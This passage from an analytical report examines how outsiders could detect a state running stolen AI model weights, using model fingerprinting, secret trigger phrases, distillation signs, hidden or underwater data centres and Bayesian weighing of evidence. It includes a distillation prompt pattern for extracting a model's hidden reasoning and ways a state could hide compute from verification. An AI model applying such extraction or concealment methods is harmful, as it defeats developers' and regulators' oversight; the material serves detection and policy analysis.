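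The tests covered only models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of the largest open-weight models. A frontier model might also get too few of these exam questions wrong, so its developer would need harder questions. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method against an operator trying to defeat it, but suggest private question sets as a partial defence.

False alarms are a problem here, as they are with satellite images. If a developer tested 1,000 anonymous services and one ran its stolen model, *Stemma* would probably flag that one and about ten others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their test as the only basis for an accusation.

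### Trigger phrases

The hidden passphrase mentioned earlier would be a more precise test. If the model's secret reply to it is a random string of ten letters, an unrelated model has about a 1 in 141 trillion chance of guessing it, so one query could be almost conclusive.

The developer has to plant the trigger before the theft, and further training might weaken it. Before relying on it, the developer should retrain some copies in the ways a thief might and check that the trigger still works. A failed trigger would not clear the suspect, because the thief might have a version without it or might have trained it away.

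Neither a trigger nor a fingerprint can distinguish a stolen copy from the original running on the developer's own servers. Chinese companies use grey-market resellers that pass requests on to American AI services, and a model reached through one of them would also give the secret reply. The developer could check for this by searching its records for the trigger phrase. If the phrase arrived when the tester sent it, the service was only reselling access. If it never reached the developer or any cloud company that lawfully hosts the model, the service was probably running its own copy.

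All of these tests need answers from the suspect model, so a state can prevent them by keeping the model inside its own agencies. Outsiders might see only a phishing email or malicious code that the model wrote and staff then edited. *Stemma* and trigger phrases both require the tester to choose the questions, which outsiders couldn't do.

If a thief uses the stolen model to hack into a network, defenders might be able to detect it by putting the trigger phrase in a decoy file for the agent to read. The agent's reply would stay on the thief's servers, so defenders could notice it only if it changed what the agent did next. This approach would need testing on agents that read thousands of files.

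### Distillation

When a rival's model resembles an American one, the main explanation other than theft is distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. CNAS (2026) explains that distillers can use these answers at several stages of training. Among the most useful outputs is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, notes that developers usually hide the full reasoning and that distillers try to extract it. In one campaign that Anthropic described, the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

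In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems," as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that the memo described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and that the White House promised in it to share intelligence with American developers.

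In the September advisory, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

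The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for later updates, though the advisory does not mention any. The agencies also infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of the six companies' AI development. A few months earlier, Just Security had found that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory.

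Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba gives a better idea of how such a campaign looks to a developer. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports on a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the queries focused on software engineering and agentic reasoning. The campaign was larger than the combined total of the three Anthropic described in February.

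Over 45 days, the campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy ordinary customer might send as many, so the campaign would be easier to recognise by comparing accounts than by examining each one. Help Net Security lists signs such as coordinated groups of accounts, usage that never pauses and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits.

A thief with the weights could produce training data without any of this. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 H100-equivalents can generate 9 to 19 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the thief could match within days what the agencies say Chinese companies took from American services over more than a year, although the agencies' figure of "billions" is too vague for an exact comparison.

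China rejects the accusations. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* quotes the Commerce Ministry as calling the campaign against distillation a pretext for "industrial monopoly". Moonshot declined to comment. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral, industry-wide method. The ministry also said American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and the advisory lacked both evidence and a legal basis. Much of this reply defends distillation in general rather than disputing particular queries, so it does not settle what the six companies did.

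If a developer can question a suspicious model, several signs can help distinguish distillation from theft.

| Sign | Stolen weights | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's records | No need for any queries | Many queries, often spread over groups of accounts |
| Secret trigger phrase | Works unless further training removed it | Almost certainly fails if the distiller never sent the phrase |
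| Mistakes on fingerprint questions | Most match | Some may match |
| Altered answers sent only to suspected distillers | Absent | May appear |
| Ability on unfamiliar tasks | Close to the original's | Often weaker than on popular benchmarks |

The agencies recommend subtly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers. A developer that recorded the changes could also use them as markers. The mistakes are a less reliable sign. Zhang and colleagues count some distilled versions as related to their source, so a high *Stemma* score may not distinguish a company that copied the weights from one that trained a model on the answers.

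An unreleased model would be easier to recognise. If only the developer's own staff had used it, a rival could not have bought access to it or distilled it through a public service. A match would then point to stolen weights, or at least to someone inside the company leaking the model's answers.

A thief could also use a stolen model to train a different one. The new model would look distilled from the original, but the developer's records might contain too few queries to explain the resemblance. This would suggest theft but not prove it, because the trainer could have used resellers or collected the original model's answers from the internet.

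### Hacking campaigns and sudden gains

A hacking campaign of unusual skill or scale might suggest that a state has a stolen model, but hackers can also misuse a model without stealing it, as some did with Claude in 2025. Investigators would first have to ask American developers whether they had any record of a similar operation. Even if the developers had none, the hackers might have used an open-weight model or one developed in their own country, or employed more people.

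A hacking campaign is evidence of theft only to the extent that it is more likely with a stolen model than without one. If analysts put the chance that a state has stolen a model at 2%, then see an attack that is three times as likely if it has, their estimate should rise to only about 6%. An attack that no otherwise available model could carry out would be stronger evidence, but researchers would need good tests of the other models the state could have used, including private Chinese ones.

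That evidence also weakens with time. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, so an ability that seems to require a stolen American model in January might be available from a Chinese one by August.

A rival laboratory that suddenly closed the whole gap would raise a similar suspicion. But more chips, better training methods or a larger distillation campaign could also produce the gain, and a company can choose the benchmarks that make its model look best. Distillation may already help Chinese companies keep the gap within seven months, so analysts who attributed the gain to it would have to explain why it suddenly worked so much better. Analysts could run a fingerprint test if the rival released the model, but if the state kept it secret, there might be no visible gain.

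Using a stolen model to speed up research might not produce a sudden gain either, because the original developer could use the same model to speed up its own work. If both sides benefited equally, the rival's own models might stay about seven months behind instead of falling further back. Analysts would then have to notice that the gap had not grown, and extra chips or better distillation could explain that equally well.

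## How much a determined state could hide, and how to weigh the signs

A state would have a fair chance of hiding 10,000 H100-equivalents, and nobody has ruled out that it could hide 100,000. Published estimates of the most a state could hide range from tens of thousands of H100-equivalents to a few million. Most of these estimates concern secret sites, so they don't limit how much computing power a state could use to run a stolen model in a known data centre.

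### Estimates of the hidden total

The threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents for satellite detection assumes that the owner does not try to hide the site. If the owner does try, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They give no probabilities and say they under-investigated concealment. They consider it relatively easy to keep a site of any size out of electricity records, because the site can generate its own power. On-site generation may also stop looking unusual as ordinary data centres adopt it.

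Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's records of who owns the world's AI chips to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten call chips, to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of small known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million with no known owner, and they use that million as their limit.

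A ceiling of a million is ten times the largest of the four deployments, so it rules out none of them. It is also a guess, because nobody has yet done the tracing, and most of the untraced chips presumably belong to ordinary businesses. More importantly, it covers only chips with no known owner, so it doesn't limit a state that borrows chips from a large internet company. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had about 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips by the end of 2025. These could count as either traced or untraced, because some records may still show the first lawful buyer.

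The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, describes a future in *AI 2040: Plan A* in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development and let each other monitor their computing. The group estimates with 80% confidence that, if China began preparing a year beforehand, it could keep 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity out of the deal without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

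These percentages refer to the start of the imagined deal, not to 2026. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario's median estimate was about 1.5 million, though one branch of the story uses about 500,000. The same percentages of the 20.2 million in Epoch's records would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000.

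Scaling the range down like this is only a rough guide, because the estimate assumes that the United States competently carries out the scenario's policies, which do not yet exist. Without them, China could probably hide a larger share. But "unambiguous" is a demanding standard, and American officials might strongly suspect a much smaller project. The median also excludes the chance that someone discovers the project after it starts. One author thinks someone would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents even without new monitoring technology, but is less sure of this than of the rest.

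A reader who discussed the scenario with the AI Futures Project was more confident in espionage, giving it an over 70% chance of exposing a covert project. But he assumed that governments had already destroyed their chip factories and were ready to bomb anyone who cheated. Intelligence agencies would then make hidden chips one of their main targets, and any large cluster would stand out. Today, though, a state running a stolen model would be hiding its chips among millions in lawful use.

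Any such estimate also goes out of date quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better algorithms and chips will let the same dangerous capability fit into smaller and smaller sites. The newest racks already run many more agents per kilowatt than older servers. A deployment that needs a conspicuous hall in 2026 might fit into an ordinary building a few years later, unless frontier models grow as fast as the hardware improves.

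### Sites under the sea

An underwater data centre consists of sealed capsules on the seabed, cooled by seawater and connected by cable to power and data lines on shore. It has no cooling towers or chillers for a satellite to photograph. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could use such a site to train a frontier model in secret.

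Underwater data centers work on a small scale. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The company ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan that hold about 400 servers each. Teague and colleagues estimate that a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Each capsule would draw 2 MW, more than outsiders have verified for any fully submerged capsule.

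Heat would rarely reveal such a cluster once it was running. Heat released 35 metres down in moving coastal water would spread so widely that the surface temperature changed by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant produces about 5,900 MW and releases the water at the surface from a single point. The researchers calculate that 150 MW could warm the surface of a lake or sheltered bay by about 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer, when the layers of water mix less.

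Sound is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, at 100 or 120 cycles a second. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone would pick up the cluster from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so a foreign navy would probably have to place the microphone inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequency, so someone would have to survey the seabed with sonar to find out what was there.

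Outsiders have a much better chance of detecting the site while the state is building it. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that a cluster this size needs. Most carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Building the capsules takes much the same skill as designing and building full-sized submarines. Between 14 and 17 countries can do that, and satellites can watch their shipyards. A state that finished the work before anyone started watching, or passed it off as a commercial project, would avoid much of the risk of detection.

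### Why broken chips matter less for inference

The main obstacle to training under the sea is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by unplugging a network part and plugging it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would need very difficult underwater repairs or a large reserve of spare equipment, and would lose a lot of time either way.

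Their study covers only training, but the same figures show why faults would disrupt a stolen model less. At Meta's fault rate, a training run on 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour, and each one could stop the whole run. When a model is used only for inference, each copy depends only on its own chips. A copy running on 144 chips, as DeepSeek's did, would be stopped by a fault about once every two weeks. With 10,000 chips, there would be about five faults a day, each stopping only one of about 70 copies.

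Even on the very pessimistic assumption that each fault permanently disabled a chip, the deployment would lose about 16% of its chips in a year. The model could keep running at lower capacity, though software would have to regroup the remaining chips into working copies. A sealed inference site might therefore need few visits from repair ships, which are one of the signs that Teague and colleagues expect to expose an underwater training cluster.

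This does not make the seabed attractive. To run 10,000 H100-equivalents there, a state would have to build capsules and lay a cable, whereas the same equipment fits in one hall on land. Teague and colleagues think underground sites, such as old mines, would be much easier to maintain, and ordinary industrial buildings easier still. Trucks and staff attract little attention at an industrial building, and its construction looks like any other. Once either kind of site opened, observers might find it more easily than an underwater one, but they would be less likely to notice it before then.

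Putting chips underground hides the roof from view, but the site still gives off heat. A deployment of 10,000 H100-equivalents has to release 8 to 13 MW of heat through air or water that eventually reaches the surface. Koopmanschap and Barten add that sensitive instruments could pick up noise, vibrations from compressors and fans, or electromagnetic emissions from the computers. These instruments would have to be near the site, so they could help confirm a suspicion but would not be useful for searching a whole country. A state could also damp the vibrations to make them harder to detect.

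### Three hidden nuclear sites

Secret nuclear facilities are a rough guide to how long a state can hide a large technical project from capable foreign agencies. Three well-documented examples are the uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in Iran and the reactor at Al Kibar in Syria.

| Site | Construction began | Exposed | Approximate delay | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2000 | August 2002 | 2 years | An announcement by an Iranian opposition group in exile |
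| Fordow | 2006 or 2007, possibly earlier | September 2009 | 2–3 years | Western intelligence work over several years |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2007, publicly in 2008 | 6 years | Photographs taken inside the building |

Each delay ends when the public or a foreign government clearly knew what the site was, though agencies had suspicions earlier. Iran admitted to international inspectors that it was building a second plant, probably after learning that the plant had been discovered. A few days later, the American, British and French leaders revealed that plant, Fordow, which Iran had dug into a mountain near Qom.

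The Al Kibar reactor in Syria is the closest parallel to a hidden data hall. American officials later said that they had noticed an odd building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. They identified it as a reactor with confidence only after they obtained photographs from inside it in 2007, through a human source or a stolen file. Israel bombed it that September.

All three sites were eventually found, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of secret sites agencies discover. The delays may also understate how long such sites stay hidden, because a site still hidden after 20 years would not be included.

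A stolen model would be harder to find than these plants in several respects. A centrifuge hall has few innocent explanations, whereas AI chips are used every day all over the world. Inspectors can collect particles of enriched uranium on a cloth, but inference leaves nothing comparable in the building. Iran had also accepted international inspections, so a suspicion could lead to a visit. Iran did not have hundreds of lawful enrichment plants in which to hide centrifuges, but a state with a large AI industry could load a stolen model onto a few of its existing servers.

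A stolen model would also have to be detected sooner than a secret enrichment plant. Natanz and Fordow were not yet enriching uranium when the world learned of them, so discovering them after two or three years still left time to respond. A state that already had the chips could start using a stolen model within weeks or months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so if detection took two years, most of the advantage from the theft would already be gone.

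A large deployment draws power and gives off heat for as long as it runs, so observers have a sign that they lacked with the Syrian reactor, which had never operated when Israel destroyed it. This sign is useful mainly for detecting a new site, because an existing data centre was already drawing the power.

### Several chances to notice

Satellites, power records, export investigations and informants each offer a separate chance to find a deployment. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be:

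P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are each channel's chance of detecting the operation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that satellites have a 30% chance, power records 20%, export investigations 20% and informants 15%. The chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 38%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 62%. Together, four fairly weak channels seem to give a reasonably good chance of detection.

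A single decision by the thief can defeat several detection methods at once. If the thief uses an existing data centre, for example, nothing new will appear in satellite images or power records, and export investigators may have nothing new to find either. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, since a building that looks normal may still draw too much power. This is true of the measurements, but the same decision can defeat both.

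Suppose the state is equally likely to build a new site or use an existing one. Satellites have a 60% chance of detecting a new site, and power records and export investigations have a 40% chance each. None of the three can detect an existing site. Informants have a 15% chance in either case. Each channel's average chance of detection is the same as before, but the combined chance is different.

| Situation | Chance that at least one channel succeeds |
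|---|---|
| Four independent channels | 62% |
| New site | 88% |
| Existing site | 15% |
| Average of the two sites | 51% |

The average detection chance falls modestly, from 62% to 51%. It differs much more between the two kinds of site, so an estimate of about half would not be accurate for either.

A lead from one channel can also guide the search in another. A customs record that names a warehouse gives analysts a reason to order better images of it, and an intercepted message may lead to a technician who is willing to talk. The formula leaves this out because it treats each channel separately. An agency that shares its leads internally might therefore do better than the formula suggests, at least against a thief who leaves a first lead.

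### Several signs at one building

Analysts face a related problem when they already have a suspicious building and want to know how suspicious to be. They can start from the odds that it holds a secret deployment and multiply by the strength of each sign:

new odds = old odds × strength of sign 1 × strength of sign 2 × …

The strength of a sign is how many times more likely it is to appear at a building that houses the deployment than at one that doesn't. Suppose one in 10,000 buildings on a list houses the deployment. One building on the list has unusually large chillers (strength 20), a flat electrical load (10) and an owner who recently bought servers through a broker (10). Together, these signs multiply the odds that it houses the deployment by 2,000, which raises the chance from 0.01% to about 17%.

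That result again assumes the signs are independent. A cold store has large chillers and a flat load for the same reason, so once analysts have seen the chillers, the load adds much less evidence. If the load's strength as a sign is really 2, the chance falls from 17% to under 4%. The purchase would still count in full, because a cold store has no reason to buy AI servers. Analysts therefore learn more from a sign with a different cause than from another sign of something they already know.

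A state's secrecy is also a sign, but usually a weak one. Teague and colleagues suggest that a country would attract suspicion if it refused to let treaty partners place sensors near its coast. It might, but governments also keep foreigners away from naval bases, and many would refuse the sensors even if they had nothing to hide.

### What it means to find nothing

Finding nothing lowers the chance that a deployment exists, but only as far as the search was capable of finding one. The formula is:

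remaining chance = prior × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − prior × d)

The prior is the chance of a deployment the analysts gave before searching, and d is the chance that the search would have found a real one. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. With a prior of 20% and a 10% chance of detection, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a deployment only to 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 18%.

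| Chance that the search would have succeeded | Remaining chance after finding nothing (20% prior) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

Finding no signs is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge new campus but almost no evidence against a container of servers. In the example with two kinds of site, if a search through all four channels finds nothing, the chance that a deployment exists falls from 20% to about 11%. But if there is one, the chance that it is in an existing data centre rises from 50% to 87%, because the search would probably have found a new site.

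Several years without a discovery may be weaker evidence against a covert deployment than they seem. If each year brought an independent 10% chance of detection, five years without a discovery would lower the 20% chance that a deployment exists to about 13%. But the 10% might instead mean that one deployment in ten is careless enough to be visible and the rest are not. The first year's search would then reveal any careless deployment, so finding nothing would lower the chance to 18%, and repeating the same search would not lower it further.

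The public also cannot tell whether an agency has found nothing or has found something and kept it secret. Western governments watched Fordow for years before they disclosed it. Official silence therefore gives someone outside government less reason to think nothing is there than it gives an analyst inside an agency.

### The four deployments assessed

The table below gives the estimated chance that foreign observers would detect each deployment within two years. The estimates are for a country that has many AI data centres and whose government keeps the model for its own agencies, while a capable foreign intelligence service is looking for such projects. "Very unlikely" means below 10%, "unlikely" 10 to 35%, "about even" 35 to 65% and "likely" 65 to 90%.

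| H100-equivalents | Location | Site detection | Use detection | Model attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | New, hidden | Very unlikely (partly measured) | Very unlikely (judgement) | Very unlikely (judgement) |
| 100 | Existing, known | Already known | Possible, but proves little (judgement) | Very unlikely (judgement) |
| 1,000 | New, hidden | Unlikely (partly measured) | Very unlikely (judgement) | Very unlikely (judgement) |
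| 1,000 | Existing, known | Already known | Possible, but proves little (judgement) | Very unlikely (judgement) |
| 10,000 | New, hidden | About even (judgement) | Unlikely (judgement) | Very unlikely (judgement) |
| 10,000 | Existing, known | Already known | Likely, but proves little (judgement) | Very unlikely (judgement) |
| 100,000 | New, hidden | Likely (judgement) | About even (judgement) | Unlikely (judgement) |
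| 100,000 | Existing, known | Already known | Likely, but proves little (judgement) | Unlikely (judgement) |

Only two entries are based on measurements, which come from Clymer's small test. Even the smallest site that the program missed in that test drew several times the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. The owners of the sites the program found were not trying to hide them, so the entries for the two larger hidden sites are judgements that allow for some success at concealment.

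Detecting inference at a known data centre proves little because many data centres exist to run it, so only evidence about the model itself would help.

The ratings for model attribution depend mostly on whether an insider reveals the secret. They rise only slowly with the size of the operation, because the secret could be limited to a few dozen people at almost any scale. One well-placed informant would change the rating in any row of the table, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how likely that is. If the state offered the model to the public, attribution could become likely at every size, since fingerprinting has worked well on smaller models that testers could query.

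The chance of detection depends as much on the country as on the size of the operation. In a country with only a handful of AI data centres, the rows for existing sites hardly apply. Foreign analysts could also watch each possible site closely, so the site detection rating for a new site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would rise from "about even" to "likely".

### False accusations and missed thefts

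How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and M is the cost of failing to act on a real theft, acting makes sense when the chance of a real theft exceeds:

F ÷ (F + M)

Ordering better satellite images or asking an ally about a shipment takes few resources. If missing a theft would do 50 times as much harm as a pointless inquiry, an inquiry is worthwhile even at a 2% chance that the suspicion is right. The building with three suspicious signs is well above that threshold at 17%, and still above it at the lower estimate of 4%.

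A public accusation has a much higher threshold. If a false accusation would do as much harm as a missed theft, the government should be more than 50% sure before it accuses a state. A false accusation would damage relations with that state and might reveal how the agency collects information. It could also lead officials to dismiss the next warning, even if that one is correct. Mistaking distillation for theft could easily lead to a false accusation.

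Some strategists have proposed that states should sabotage a rival's dangerous AI projects by hacking them or even bombing data centres. If a mistaken attack would do nine times as much harm as a missed theft, a state should attack only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival is running a stolen model. The United States and its allies made a serious error of this kind in 2003, when they invaded Iraq partly because they believed that it had weapons of mass destruction. Searchers found no stockpiles afterwards. Some analysts had taken Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

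Nuclear deterrence has clearer warning signs than AI does. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI 2040 scenario, its writer notes that radar stations can detect a missile launch and that each side knows the other can see it. With AI, he says, it is as if a panel of quarrelling experts had to agree on whether the missiles had been launched. He is discussing dangerous AI development rather than theft, but the evidence for a stolen model would be at least as open to dispute.

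An undetected theft does more harm the larger the deployment is and the further the stolen model is ahead of its rivals. Running the model on a hundred chips to study it does less harm than running it on 10,000 for hacking or research. The harm from a stolen model declines as other models catch up, but a developer who never learns of the theft may not fix the weakness that allowed it, and the thief could use it again to steal the next model.

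Developers and governments can limit that harm without accusing anyone. A developer who suspects a theft can close the route the thief probably used, change passwords and plant trigger phrases in future models. A government can warn the operators of power grids and hospitals to prepare for more capable attacks. These steps are useful even if the suspicion is wrong, so they make sense even when the probability is far too low to justify naming a culprit.
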